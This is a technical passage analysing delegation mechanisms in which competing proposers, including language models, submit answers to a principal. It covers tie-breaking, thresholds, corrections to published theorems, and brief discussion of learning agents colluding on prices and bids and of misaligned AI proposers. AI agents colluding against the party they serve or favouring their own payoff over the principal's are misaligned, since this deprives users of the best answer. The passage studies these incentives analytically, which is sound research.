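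Now suppose the principal announces that ties always go to Proposer 1. If both submit the poor answer, Proposer 2 earns nothing. It can earn 0.1 by switching to the good answer, so both submitting the poor answer is no longer an equilibrium. Proposer 1 then has to submit its good answer too, and wins the tie. Every equilibrium under this rule gives the principal 0.9.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues therefore require a deterministic tie-breaking rule. With a coin toss, two proposers can both expect to earn something, and the theorem's proof requires that only one does. More competitors would also help in this example. If n proposers with these candidates all submit the poor answer, each expects 0.9/n, which falls below 0.1 once n reaches ten.

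Exact ties are unlikely if x is a fine measurement, but they are common if the principal grades submissions from 1 to 5 or only checks whether they pass a test. She doesn't have to favour the same proposer every time. She can draw the order by lot, as long as she announces it before anyone submits. A draw held after the submissions have been made has the same effect as the coin toss.

### When proposers could see rivals' candidates

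Complete information is a strong assumption, because it covers answers that rivals found but never submitted. It could hold approximately in a small field where everyone knows what everyone else is working on, or among software agents that record their drafts in a shared workspace. Similarity between proposers isn't enough, because two copies of one language model have information about the distribution of each other's answers, but not about which answers the other generated. In the system that Zhu and colleagues describe, the models see only how the principal ranked the submissions, not each other's submissions.

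The principal could get the same result without revealing unsubmitted candidates, by making submissions public and letting proposers replace theirs with better ones until nobody wants to. A runner-up that sees a winning submission worth 0.60 will replace its own with the one worth 0.80, and the leader will respond with the one worth 0.85. This resembles an ascending auction and has the same problem if the deadline is fixed: proposers can wait until the last moment to submit, and then they must again guess what their rivals will submit.

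Bechtel and Dughmi describe a rule that works without public submissions. In its simplest form, the proposers privately report all their candidates to the principal. She picks the proposer whose candidate has the highest x, then adopts that proposer's favourite among its candidates that beat every candidate the others hold. In the example with the runner-up at 0.80, she would adopt the candidate worth 0.85, just as under complete information. Honest reporting is the best strategy whatever the others do, because a proposer's report affects whether it wins but not the value it has to beat. The general version lets the principal adjust each candidate's x before comparing them. Bechtel and Dughmi leave open whether such rules are the best available.

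The principal has to keep her promise, which is difficult because she sees the candidate worth 0.95 before she adopts the one worth 0.85. If the proposers suspect that she will take the better one, the leader has a reason to leave it out of its report.

### Repeated competitions

Proposers who compete many times can learn what it takes to win. This could replace seeing their rivals' candidates if all proposers hold the same candidates in every round, but if they find new ones each time, they can learn only about the distribution of candidates from past results.

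The closest experimental evidence comes from auctions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two bidders who both valued an item at 1 and met in a million first-price auctions. They ran this simulation 1,000 times. Each bidder used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In a single auction, both should bid the highest amount available below 1. The learners instead settled on bids averaging 0.24.

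The bidders bid competitively once they also learned the lowest bid that would have won, because this changed how they updated their estimates of what each bid pays. Suppose both bid 0.3 until one tries 0.4 and wins. A bidder that learns only whether it won updates its estimate just for the bid it made. Its estimate for 0.3 still reflects earlier wins, so both bidders soon drift back to 0.3. A bidder that knows the winning amount can also work out that 0.3 would have lost, so it lowers that estimate too.

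A principal could similarly publish the x of each winning proposal, so that losers know which of their other candidates would have won. They would learn less from a ranking, because it does not show how far behind they were. This is only an analogy, since proposers, unlike bidders, can offer only the candidates they hold.

More information can also help proposers collude. Banchio and Skrzypacz note that in the standard theory of repeated games, better monitoring makes collusion more stable because the others can notice and punish anyone who stops colluding. Their simple learners behaved differently, partly because they kept no record of past rounds and so could not plan a punishment.

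In the tie example, more deliberate proposers could agree to take turns winning. Ties still go to Proposer 1, and both proposers hold the same two answers in every round. One submits its poor answer while the other submits nothing, so each earns 0.9 every second round. If either breaks the agreement, both go back to submitting their good answers, which pays Proposer 1 only 0.1 a round and Proposer 2 nothing. Proposer 1 is more tempted to cheat, because on Proposer 2's turn it can submit its own poor answer and win the tie. But it gains nothing overall by cheating if it values a payoff in the next round at about 67% or more of the same payoff now. The principal gets 0.5 in every round, so the tie-breaking rule no longer protects her as it did in a single competition. The proposers don't need to see each other's candidates, because they can detect cheating from who wins.

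There is good evidence that learning programs can reach this kind of arrangement when they set prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews experiments in which independent learners arrived at prices above the competitive level, punished a competitor that cut its price, and then returned to the high price. It also cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Most of this research concerns two firms. Theory and laboratory experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder with more firms. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added a third bidder, revenue rose, but the bidders still colluded to some extent.

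Whether sellers can collude also depends on how they learn. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that two sellers can reach arbitrarily high prices even when both minimise regret, meaning that in the long run neither could have done much better by sticking to any single price. By contrast, learners that avoid dominated choices cannot collude, as the paper's title indicates.

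None of these experiments used proposers with a limited set of candidates. Hajiaghayi and colleagues list repeated interaction as future work. The repeated version in Hajiaghayi and Shin's later reading list has only one agent, so it can't show whether rivals would learn to compete or take turns.

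## Payoffs opposed to the principal's, and proposers of unequal strength

Competition under incomplete information has worked well so far partly because each proposer's payoff was independent of the principal's value, and partly because the proposers were equally strong. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that the principal can lose almost everything if either condition fails.

### When every proposer submits its worst candidate

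Theorem 6.4 keeps the proposers symmetric but makes y depend on x. Suppose a proposer expects each rival to submit the candidate that the principal likes least. A submission worth x then beats a rival whenever at least one of that rival's k candidates is worth less than x. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, it beats all n − 1 rivals with probability

W = (1 − (1 − x)^k)^(n−1)

The proof then sets the proposer's own payoff to y = 1/W². (The printed formula has an exponent in the wrong place, but the next line of the proof requires this version.) The expected payoff from submitting x is W · y, or 1/W. A better candidate has a higher W and so a lower expected payoff, which means the proposer does best by submitting its worst candidate. The same is true of every other proposer, so it is an equilibrium for all of them to submit their worst candidates.

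With two proposers and five candidates each, the numbers are as follows.

| Principal's value (x) | Own payoff (y) | Chance of winning if the rival submits its worst | Expected payoff if the rival submits its worst | Expected payoff if the rival submits its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.963 | 0.410 | 2.442 | 0.0001 |
| 0.3 | 1.445 | 0.832 | 1.202 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 1.066 | 0.969 | 1.032 | 0.033 |
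| 0.9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.590 |

The proposer's payoff hardly changes over much of the range, although the paper describes it as strongly negatively correlated with the principal's. A candidate worth 0.5 to the principal gives the proposer a payoff only about 7% higher than one worth 0.9. That is enough to make the proposer prefer the worse candidate when its rival submits its worst, because the worse candidate already wins 97% of the time and the better one can add only three percentage points.

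The principal receives the best of n worst candidates. Her loss is larger than the theorem's lower bound, (k − 1)/(k + 1) − √(ln n/(2k + 3)).

| Proposers (n) | Candidates each (k) | First-best | What the principal gets | Exact loss | Bound in Theorem 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.909 | 0.242 | 0.667 | 0.436 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.962 | 0.350 | 0.612 | 0.315 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.980 | 0.427 | 0.553 | 0.246 |
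| 5 | 20 | 0.990 | 0.106 | 0.884 | 0.711 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.998 | 0.023 | 0.976 | 0.891 |

The principal's outcome improves slowly as more proposers are added. It gets worse as each proposer has more candidates to choose from, because the worst of 100 candidates is worse than the worst of five.

If the five proposers with five candidates each could see one another's candidates, the principal would get about 0.95 instead of 0.35, even with these payoffs.

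### The same example also has a good equilibrium

The last column of the first table shows that if the rival submits its best candidate instead, the proposer does best by submitting its own best candidate too. This holds for any number of proposers and for two or more candidates, so everyone submitting their principal-best candidate is also an exact equilibrium of the example, and it gives the principal the first-best. The paper does not mention this equilibrium, but it follows from the paper's payoff function. It does not contradict Theorem 6.4, which is about the worst equilibrium.

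Which equilibrium occurs depends on what proposers expect of one another. They all prefer the one in which everyone submits their worst candidate, because a proposer's expected payoff is then at least 1 whatever candidates it holds, whereas it is at most 1 when everyone submits their best. Proposers who could coordinate would therefore have a reason to choose that equilibrium, which is the worst one for the principal.

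The theorem is stated for every prior-independent rule, but its proof covers only the rule of adopting the submission with the highest x. Bechtel and Dughmi's private-reporting rule also uses no knowledge of the distributions, and it does not fail in the example, because the principal still gets a candidate at least as good as the runner-up's best.

The example also needs payoffs without an upper limit. A candidate near the bottom of the range almost never wins, so only an enormous payoff could make it worth submitting. With two proposers, however, capping y at 100 would change the payoffs only of candidates worth less than about 0.02, so an approximate version of the bad equilibrium would probably survive.

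It matters more that all the proposers share the same payoff function. Suppose one of the five proposers, each with five candidates, earns more from answers the principal likes more. It submits its best candidate, so the principal gets at least 0.833 on average. The other four now face a strong competitor. If three of them submit their worst, the fourth does better by submitting its best, so the bad equilibrium no longer holds.

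*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) finds a similar benefit from diversity in another setting, where a user interacts with several AI agents that are misaligned in different ways. Competition can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned agent if her utility function is close to some weighted average of the agents' utility functions. Such an average is easier to find when the agents are more varied. In Theorem 6.4, the proposers all have the same payoff function, which falls as x rises, so every weighted average of their payoff functions is that same function.

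### How quickly the payoff has to fall

A simple criterion, which is not in the paper, shows how much opposition competition can overcome. Suppose that y is a fixed function of x, that x is uniform between 0 and 1, and that rivals submit their best candidates. A submission then wins with probability x^m, where m = k(n − 1) is the number of rival candidates. Raising x by 1% raises the chance of winning by about m%. The better candidate is therefore the better submission as long as a 1% rise in x costs the proposer less than about m% of y. In calculus terms, the condition is

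−x · y′(x)/y(x) < m

If this condition holds at every x, the proposer always submits whichever of its candidates is best for the principal. If it fails over part of the range, the proposer is misaligned only when its candidates happen to make the lower x worthwhile. For other distributions of x, the same condition applies with x replaced by the share of candidates worth less than x.

For five proposers with five candidates each, m is 20, so competition can overcome a payoff that falls by up to 20% for each 1% rise in x. But if rivals submit their worst candidates, a 1% rise in x increases the chance of winning by at most (n − 1)%, which is 4% here, and by only about 0.6% at x = 0.5.

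If payoffs have the form y = 1/x^c, each 1% rise in x lowers y by about c%. For these five proposers, everyone submitting their best is an equilibrium if c is below 20, and everyone submitting their worst is an equilibrium if c is at least 4, so both are equilibria when c is between 4 and 20. In general, with n proposers holding k candidates each, both are equilibria when c is between n − 1 and k(n − 1), so the range widens as proposers hold more candidates.

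Payoffs can also be completely opposed to the principal's without doing much harm. Let y = 1 − x, which has a correlation of −1 with x. A 1% rise in x lowers y by 9% at x = 0.90 and by 19% at x = 0.95, both less than the 20% that competition can overcome. The loss exceeds 20% only when x is above 20/21, or about 0.952, where the proposer's own payoff is so small that even a small loss is a large share of it. If rivals submit their best, a proposer with these payoffs is aligned about 94% of the time, compared with 91.5% for independent payoffs.

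### Why the correlation between x and y is the wrong test

Conversely, the correlation can be positive when alignment is poor. Let y = x + 0.2 when x is below 0.8, and y = 1 − x when it is above. The proposer and the principal agree about most answers but disagree about the best ones. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, so is y, and their correlation is 0.024.

Suppose that there are three proposers with five candidates each, so m is 10, and one of them holds candidates worth 0.98 and 0.91.

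| Principal's value (x) | Own payoff (y) | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.817 | 0.016 |
| 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.389 | 0.035 |

It submits the candidate worth 0.91. The problem did not show up in the correlation because the correlation weights all candidates equally, while the proposer almost always chooses among its top few.

In this example, each proposer is aligned about 66% of the time, compared with 85% if x and y were independent. All three are aligned about 28% of the time, below the 32% lower bound that Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved for independent payoffs.

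The example with three proposers contradicts Lemma 3 in Zhu and colleagues' extension of that bound. They argue that independence is unrealistic for language models because the principal and the proposers all respond to the same question, so they assume only that the correlation between x and y is not negative. The lemma states that a positive correlation makes alignment at least as likely as independence does, which would let them keep the old bound.

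The proof has two errors. First, it infers from positive correlation that the payoff distribution of a candidate with a higher x *stochastically dominates* that of a candidate with a lower x. This means that, for any amount t, the candidate with the higher x is at least as likely to have a payoff above t. Correlation does not imply this. In the example, a candidate worth 0.79 has a payoff of 0.99, and one worth 0.90 has a payoff of 0.10.

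Assuming stochastic dominance would fix that step, but the proof also assumes that the payoffs of a proposer's other candidates are stochastically no higher than those of candidates in general. The candidates a proposer is tempted to propose instead of its best one are usually nearly as good, so dominance would tend to make their payoffs higher than average too, contrary to that assumption.

A second example shows that this matters. Suppose every candidate in the lower half of the range pays 0.01, and each one in the upper half pays 0.01 or 1 with equal probability. A higher x never makes a high payoff less likely, so stochastic dominance holds. A proposer with many candidates will nearly always have its top two in the upper half, so the chance that the best pays 0.01 while the runner-up pays 1 is about 1/4. If payoffs were independent of x but had the same overall frequencies, three quarters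 of candidates would pay 0.01, and the chance would be 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/16. With five proposers and 20 candidates each, a proposer is aligned 79% of the time under the positive relationship and 82% under independence.

A narrower assumption that does work is that y is the product of two factors, one that never falls as x rises and one that is independent of x. The first factor is at least as high for the principal-best candidate as for any alternative, so alignment is at least as likely as it would be with the independent factor alone. If the independent factor is uniform between 0 and 1, the original bound applies.

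The approximate-equilibrium guarantee that Zhu and colleagues derive from the lemma is so loose that the error may not affect it. But the positive correlations they measured do not show that their language models were aligned in this sense. A better test would take each proposer's few candidates with the highest x and check how often a candidate below the top one would give the proposer a payoff enough higher to make up for its lower chance of winning.

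### A proposer that cannot lose

Competition also fails when all of one proposer's candidates beat all of its rivals' candidates. Hajiaghayi and colleagues call such a proposer a super-agent. It wins whatever it submits, so it submits the candidate that pays it most, like the unscreened single agent in *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025). It doesn't need to see its rivals' candidates to know that it can do this.

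Theorem 5.10 shows how badly a prior-independent rule can do with such a proposer. Suppose that x ranges from 0 to 1 and that the dominant proposer always has two candidates, one with x = 0.99 and y = 5, and the other with x = 0.01 and y = 10. Its rivals' candidates all have x below 0.01. If the principal accepts any candidate, the dominant proposer submits the second, and the principal loses 0.98 relative to the first. The loss approaches 1 as the two x values approach 1 and 0.

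The principal could refuse low-value answers, but according to the proof this is just as risky if she doesn't know the distributions, because the answer she refuses may be almost the best one possible. That argument only works if she doesn't know the scale of x either. If she knows that x runs from 0 to 1, she can refuse everything below 0.5. She then gets an answer worth at least 0.5 if anyone has one, and otherwise loses less than 0.5 by getting nothing. The theorem therefore overstates the risk for a principal who marks answers on a fixed scale.

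Theorem 5.5 shows that knowing the distributions does not fully solve the problem. The dominant proposer again has two candidates. The safe one is always worth 1 to the principal and 10 to the proposer. The risky one is worth 5 to the proposer, and its value to the principal is 100 with probability 1/100 and about 0.01 otherwise. A principal who always got the better of the two would receive 1.99 on average.

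If the principal accepts the safe candidate, the proposer always submits it, and she gets 1. If she refuses it, the proposer submits the risky one, and she gets 1.01 on average. She has to choose before she knows whether the risky candidate is worth 100, so she gets only about half the first-best either way. Making the large value rarer and proportionally larger brings her share arbitrarily close to half. She can always secure at least half with a suitable threshold, so adding rivals does not improve the guarantee if one proposer may be dominant.

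The proof considers only rules that accept or refuse each candidate for certain, and in this example the principal could do better with a lottery. Suppose she always accepts the risky candidate when it is worth 100, never accepts it otherwise, and accepts the safe candidate slightly less than half the time. Submitting the safe candidate is then worth slightly less than 5 to the proposer, so it submits the risky one whenever that is worth 100. The principal gets almost 1.5 on average. This works only because the safe candidate pays the proposer just twice as much as the risky one. If it paid 1,000 instead of 10, she could accept it no more than about one time in 200, and the lottery would be almost worthless. With that change to the example, the theorem's conclusion still holds.

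### A proposer that is only somewhat stronger

A dominant proposer is an extreme case. It shows that competition needs some limit on how unequal the proposers are, but it doesn't show that they must be symmetric, although Zhu and colleagues cite it as evidence for that. Under complete information, the principal still gets a candidate at least as good as the runner-up's best in every equilibrium, even when the proposers are unequal. This guarantee becomes less valuable as the runner-up gets weaker.

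Suppose the leader has five candidates with x uniform between 0 and 1, while its rivals' candidates have x uniform between 0 and a lower limit, c. There are so many rivals that their best candidate is almost certainly worth about c. To win, the leader must submit a candidate worth more than c, if it has one, but it can choose freely among those above c.

| Upper limit of rivals' candidates (c) | Chance that the leader has at least two candidates above c | Principal's average loss if x and y are independent | Loss if y falls as x rises |
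|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.263 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.094 | 0.188 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.233 | 0.467 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The last row shows a dominant proposer. In the first row, the rivals' candidates are worth 20% less than the leader's on average, but the principal loses very little. The leader rarely has more than one candidate that the rivals cannot match, and when it does, all of them are good.

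A proposer can also be stronger because it has searched more. Suppose five proposers draw candidates from the same distribution, with x and y independent and uniform, but one has 50 candidates and the others have five each. Under incomplete information, the large proposer faces only 20 rival candidates and has 49 alternatives to its best one. If it expects the others to submit their best, it is aligned about 56% of the time. Each small proposer faces 65 rival candidates and is aligned about 97% of the time.

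The large proposer has a 50/70 chance of holding the best candidate overall, so the least aligned proposer is also the most likely to have what the principal wants. If all five proposers act on this calculation, she gets the first-best answer about 68% of the time. If the 70 candidates were divided equally among them, she would get it about 90% of the time. Her losses are usually small, as they are with equal proposers.

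Hajiaghayi and colleagues suggest that a grant agency could create similar conditions by shortlisting investigators with comparable publication records. The investigators need not be closely matched, because weaker rivals restrain a strong proposer when their best answers could beat those it would prefer to submit, even if they could never beat its best answer.

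## Minimum standards, and whether competition or the larger pool does the work

So far the principal has mostly accepted whichever submission she ranked highest. If she knows roughly how good answers tend to be, she can also announce a minimum standard that submissions must meet. This works even when there is only one proposer, so it is harder to tell how much of the benefit of having several proposers comes from competition between them.

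### A threshold with one proposer

A lone proposer facing a threshold submits whichever of its candidates pays it most among those that meet the threshold. Raising the threshold rules out more poor answers but also makes it more likely that the principal has to reject everything.

Suppose the proposer holds five candidates, with x uniform between 0 and 1. The best of them is worth 0.833 on average.

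| Threshold | Chance that nothing is acceptable | Principal's result if y falls as x rises | Result if x and y are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 0.65 | 12% | 0.688 | 0.729 |
| 0.87 | 50% | 0.465 | 0.468 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.220 | 0.221 |

When the proposer wants the opposite of what the principal wants, a threshold of 0.65 raises her payoff from 20% to 83% of the first-best. But if the payoffs are independent, a threshold of 0.95 is worse than no threshold.

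The principal also has to enforce the threshold she announces. A proposer might have one candidate worth 0.6 to her and another worth 0.7, and prefer the first. If it expects her to accept 0.6 rather than go without, it will submit that candidate even though it falls below the threshold.

### Why half the first-best is always within reach

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that some threshold gives the principal at least half the first-best, regardless of how x is distributed or how the proposer's payoffs relate to x. In the proof, let M be the x of the best candidate the proposer holds, so that the first-best is E[M], the average of M. If the threshold t is the median of M, the proposer has an acceptable candidate exactly half the time, ignoring ties.

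Whenever the principal accepts an answer, she gets t plus whatever the answer is worth above t. The first part contributes t/2 on average.

For the second part, take any one candidate. All the candidates together fall below t with probability 1/2, so the others fall below t with probability at least 1/2. When they do, and this candidate is above t, the proposer has nothing else to submit, and the principal gets the candidate's full excess over t. Since the candidates are independent, each one contributes at least half of its expected excess. The excesses of all the candidates add up to at least the excess of the best one, which averages at least E[M] − t. The principal therefore gets at least

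t/2 + (E[M] − t)/2 = E[M]/2

The proposer's payoffs do not appear anywhere in this argument. It relies only on the cases where the proposer has no choice.

The same argument proves a *prophet inequality*, a result from the theory of gambling. A gambler sees a series of random values one at a time and must either take the current one and stop or let it go for good. A prophet who knew all the values in advance would take the highest. Ester Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that a gambler who takes the first value above a suitable threshold gets at least half of what the prophet gets on average. Kleinberg and Kleinberg noticed that a proposer behaves like this gambler if we order its candidates from highest y to lowest, because it submits the first one that meets the threshold.

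Hajiaghayi and colleagues showed that no threshold can guarantee more than half in general, using an example in which a dominant proposer holds a safe and a risky candidate. In the gambler's version, a sure value of 1 comes first, followed by a value that is 1/ε with a small probability ε and close to zero otherwise. The gambler averages about 1 with either choice, while the prophet averages almost 2.

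If x and y are independent and the candidates all come from one continuous distribution, a threshold can secure 1 − 1/e of the first-best, E[M], or about 63%. The principal sets the threshold so that the proposer has at least one acceptable candidate with probability 1 − 1/e. The expected number of acceptable candidates is then at most one, so the total amount by which candidates exceed the threshold is, on average, no more than the average excess of a single acceptable candidate. The best candidate's excess can't be more than this total, so E[M] is no higher than the average value of an acceptable candidate. Because y is independent of x, the principal also gets this average whenever she accepts something.

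A principal who can also see y can do better by demanding a higher x from answers that are worth more to the proposer. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that her guaranteed share then approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows.

*Simple Delegated Choice* (2024) studies a related model with one agent and compares thresholds with the best deterministic rule instead of the first-best. When the values of the possible actions are independent, some threshold always achieves at least a third of what the best deterministic rule achieves.

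### What the principal has to know

To find the median of M, the principal needs the distribution of x and the number of candidates, but not y. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing how hard the proposer has searched matters more than knowing how much the proposed answer is worth to the proposer.

In the uniform example, the principal's best threshold is about 0.65 when the proposer has five candidates and their payoffs to him oppose hers. With that threshold, she rejects everything 42% of the time if the proposer has only two candidates. If he has 20, she gets about 0.70, whereas a threshold of 0.85 would have given her 0.86.

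The median is a cautious choice for a principal who wants a guarantee that holds for every distribution, but it isn't the best threshold for most distributions. With five uniform candidates, the median of M is 0.87. A principal who uses that threshold rejects everything half the time and gets 0.465 on average, when she could get 0.688.

Coarse grades cause a smaller problem. If the principal marks answers from 1 to 5, there may be no grade that the best candidate reaches exactly half the time. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that one of two rules still works: accepting answers at the median grade and above or accepting only those above it.

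### The same threshold for several proposers

A principal with several proposers can apply the threshold she would have set for one proposer who held all their candidates. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.3 that this threshold again gives her at least half the first-best, even if the proposers are unequal.

The argument starts from the candidate that a lone proposer would submit. When there are several proposers, one of them holds this candidate, and it is also that proposer's favourite acceptable one. If that proposer submits something else, it gains no more by doing so, so the assumption of Pareto-optimal play implies that the alternative is worth at least as much to the principal. The winning submission must be worth at least as much to the principal as whatever that proposer submits.

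Theorem E.3 compares one proposer with several at equal effort. For any rule the principal might use with one proposer, some single-proposal rule gives her at least as much when several proposers divide the same number of candidates between them, provided they draw from the same distribution and have the same payoff function. Zhu and colleagues make the same comparison for language models, holding the total number of sampled answers fixed.

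Hajiaghayi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a crowdsourcing platform. A requester has $100, and each solution costs her $10 in worker effort. She can pay one worker to find ten solutions and submit one, or five workers to find two each and submit one each. If finding a solution takes five minutes and checking one takes her t minutes, one worker takes 50 + t minutes and five take 10 + 5t. The five workers finish sooner if she can check a solution in less than ten minutes.

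The theorem doesn't show how much better five workers are than one. Suppose x is uniform, every worker submits the acceptable solution the requester likes least, and she sets the best common threshold in each case. A calculation not in the paper then gives her 0.783 with one worker and 0.879 with five, compared with a first-best of 0.909.

These workers do not compete, since each submits the worst solution that the principal will accept, whatever the others do. The principal gains because she can choose the best of five submissions. She couldn't get the same benefit by asking one worker for five submissions, because that worker would leave out any solution that might displace its favourite. When there are five workers, none of them can hold back the others' solutions.

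### An error in the published bound

For symmetric proposers, Hajiaghayi and colleagues also look for a threshold that gets closer to the first-best as the number of candidates grows. Let N = nk be the number of candidates held by all the proposers together, and let x be uniform. At least one candidate meets a threshold t with probability 1 − t^N, so the principal gets at least

t(1 − t^N)

The guaranteed result is largest when t = (1/(N + 1))^(1/N), where it equals t · N/(N + 1). The first-best is N/(N + 1), which is larger by a factor of 1/t, or (N + 1)^(1/N).

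The ratio printed in Theorem 5.8 is (N/(N + 1))^(−1/N), which is much closer to 1. The proof in Appendix F.5 uses the right threshold but substitutes it into the formula incorrectly.

| Candidates in total (N) | Threshold | Chance that nothing is acceptable | Guaranteed result | Corrected ratio | Printed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.787 | 9.1% | 0.715 | 1.271 | 1.010 |
| 25 | 0.878 | 3.8% | 0.844 | 1.139 | 1.002 |
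| 100 | 0.955 | 1.0% | 0.945 | 1.047 | 1.000 |

The printed ratio for a common threshold cannot be proved, because it is wrong in a small case. In that case, two proposers have two candidates each, information is complete, and payoffs fall as x rises. The best common threshold is 0.41, which gives a ratio of 1.07, but the printed formula gives 1.06.

The theorem's main conclusion still holds, because the corrected ratio also approaches 1, though more slowly. The theorem also covers other distributions on the range from 0 to 1 if the probability of a value below x is at most x^α for some positive α. These need the same correction, with αN in place of N in the threshold.

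The corrected bound depends only on N, the total number of candidates. The guarantee is the same for one proposer with 25 candidates as for five proposers with five each, because the proof counts only the threshold itself and does not include any gain competition might add.

### Proposers who submit the worst acceptable answer

Bechtel and Dughmi ask what the principal can secure from several symmetric proposers if competition does not help her. Their *adversarial* proposers have no payoffs. Each submits the candidate the principal likes least among those with some chance of winning.

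Their guarantee extends the median proof. (They write k for the number of proposers, which is n here.) The principal sets one threshold t for everyone, chosen so that a given proposer has nothing acceptable with probability p. At least one of the n proposers then has something acceptable with probability 1 − p^n. The proposer with the best candidate overall has no other acceptable candidate with probability at least p, and then has to submit the best one. So the principal gets at least

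(1 − p^n) · t + p · (E[M] − t)

where M is now the x of the best candidate anyone holds. If p is chosen so that 1 − p^n = p, this equals p · E[M]. With one proposer, p is 1/2 and the threshold is the median again. As n grows, p approaches 1, and the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to ln n/n.

Unlike Theorem 5.8, this result needs no condition on the distribution, and the share doesn't depend on how many candidates each proposer holds. A proposer's candidates can also have different distributions, as long as every proposer has an equivalent set. Bechtel and Dughmi get the same share when the principal randomly divides a common pool of possible answers among the proposers. A grant agency could do this by assigning topics to investigators at random, so that no investigator is sure to hold all the promising ones.

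They also prove that no rule can guarantee more than 1 − 1/(2n + 1) of the first-best. In their example, each of n proposers has two candidates, and each candidate is worth 1/ε with a small probability ε and 1 otherwise. The first-best is about 2n + 1, but the principal can get only about 2n. She can accept only candidates worth 1/ε and get nothing when there are none, or she can also accept a candidate worth 1 from some proposer, who will then submit it even when he has one worth 1/ε.

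A slightly modified version of the example, which is not in the paper, gives a tighter limit. Suppose each of a proposer's k candidates is worth 1/ε with probability ε/k and 1 otherwise. Each proposer's chance of a rare answer is worth 1 to the principal on average, so the first-best is about n + 1. If she accepts only rare answers, she gets n. If she also accepts ordinary answers from one proposer, she gains 1 from always having something to adopt but loses the 1 she would have had from that proposer's rare answers. Either way she gets n/(n + 1) of the first-best. Bechtel and Dughmi let her set a separate standard for each candidate a proposer holds, which helps her slightly in this example, but the advantage disappears as k grows. With one proposer, the limit is the familiar half.

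| Proposers (n) | Share guaranteed by a threshold | Published limit | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.755 | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.835 | 0.952 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.967 | 0.995 | 0.990 |

### From adversarial to self-interested proposers

Real proposers want to win with an answer that suits them, and they don't want to harm the principal. Bechtel and Dughmi show that what she can guarantee herself is the same as it would be if the proposers did want to harm her.

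One direction is easy to show. An adversarial proposer already chooses the worst submission that could win, so a self-interested one can't do worse for the principal. With a threshold, this holds in every equilibrium. A proposer with an acceptable candidate always has some chance that no one else has one, so it won't submit something the principal would refuse.

In the other direction, Bechtel and Dughmi construct payoffs that make self-interested proposers behave exactly like adversarial ones. They assume symmetric proposers and a finite number of possible values of x. Let P be the probability that all of a proposer's rivals hold only the worst possible answer. Any submission that can win does so with probability at least P, so switching to a better answer multiplies the chance of winning by at most 1/P. If each step up in x multiplies the payoff by P/2, the better answer earns at most half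 as much on average. The proposer then submits the worst answer that can win, whatever its rivals do.

Bechtel and Dughmi attribute the gain from adding proposers to the larger pool of acceptable options, and conclude that it is not, in general, due to competition.

How much we can learn from this about a given competition depends on P. When good answers are rare, as in the examples with a value of 1/ε, P is close to 1. An ordinary answer then only has to be worth slightly more than twice as much to the proposer as a rare one. That could easily happen, and competition wouldn't help, because the proposer can be fairly sure its rivals have only ordinary answers.

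If good answers are common, the construction needs extreme payoffs. Suppose five proposers hold five candidates each, and the principal's five grades are equally likely. All 20 rival candidates have the lowest grade with probability (1/5)^20, or about one in 95 trillion. A proposer's payoff from each grade would then have to be about 190 trillion times the payoff from the next grade up. Milder payoffs can also lead everyone to submit their worst candidates, as the previous section showed, but in that case the proposers also had a good equilibrium.

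### What competition adds

Hajiaghayi and colleagues credit their good results to the tension between competing agents. In their reading list, Hajiaghayi and Shin also attribute the principal's benefit to competition. The figures below show why Bechtel and Dughmi can reach such a different conclusion about the same model. The figures assume that x is uniform and that payoffs fall as x rises. Except in the last row, the proposers submit their worst acceptable candidates. Each case uses its best threshold. The first-best is 0.833 with five candidates and 0.962 with 25.

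| Who holds the candidates | Threshold | Do they compete? | Principal's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposer with 5 | 0.65 | No | 0.688 |
| One proposer with 25 | 0.87 | No | 0.877 |
| Five proposers with 5 each | 0.83 | No | 0.936 |
| Five proposers with 5 each | None | No | 0.350 |
| Five proposers with 5 each | None | Yes, with complete information | 0.954 |

Suppose a principal starts with a good threshold and one proposer who has five candidates. She gains 0.189 when the pool grows to 25 candidates, and another 0.059 when that pool is divided among five proposers, because she then sees more submissions. Competition could add at most 0.026 more, so it matters little in this comparison, which is the one Bechtel and Dughmi have in mind.

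A principal who cannot set a threshold gets 0.350 from the five proposers if they don't compete and 0.954 if they do. Hajiaghayi and colleagues emphasise this case, since most of their results about competition concern rules that use no knowledge of the distributions. Competition gives the principal much of the value she would otherwise need that knowledge to get.

Bechtel and Dughmi also study only incomplete information, while the strongest results of Hajiaghayi and colleagues need complete information, meaning that proposers can see one another's candidates. The winning answer is then always at least as good as the runner-up's best. With symmetric proposers and a continuous distribution of x, the principal gets the best candidate overall with probability above 1 − 1/n, as an earlier section showed. Because this probability doesn't depend on how good the candidate is, her share of the first-best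 is also above 1 − 1/n. For five proposers that is more than 80%, compared with the 75.5% that Bechtel and Dughmi guarantee with a threshold. For ten it is more than 90%, compared with 83.5%. So under complete information, competition alone can guarantee more than the best known threshold guarantee for proposers who don't compete, and the principal doesn't need to know the distribution.

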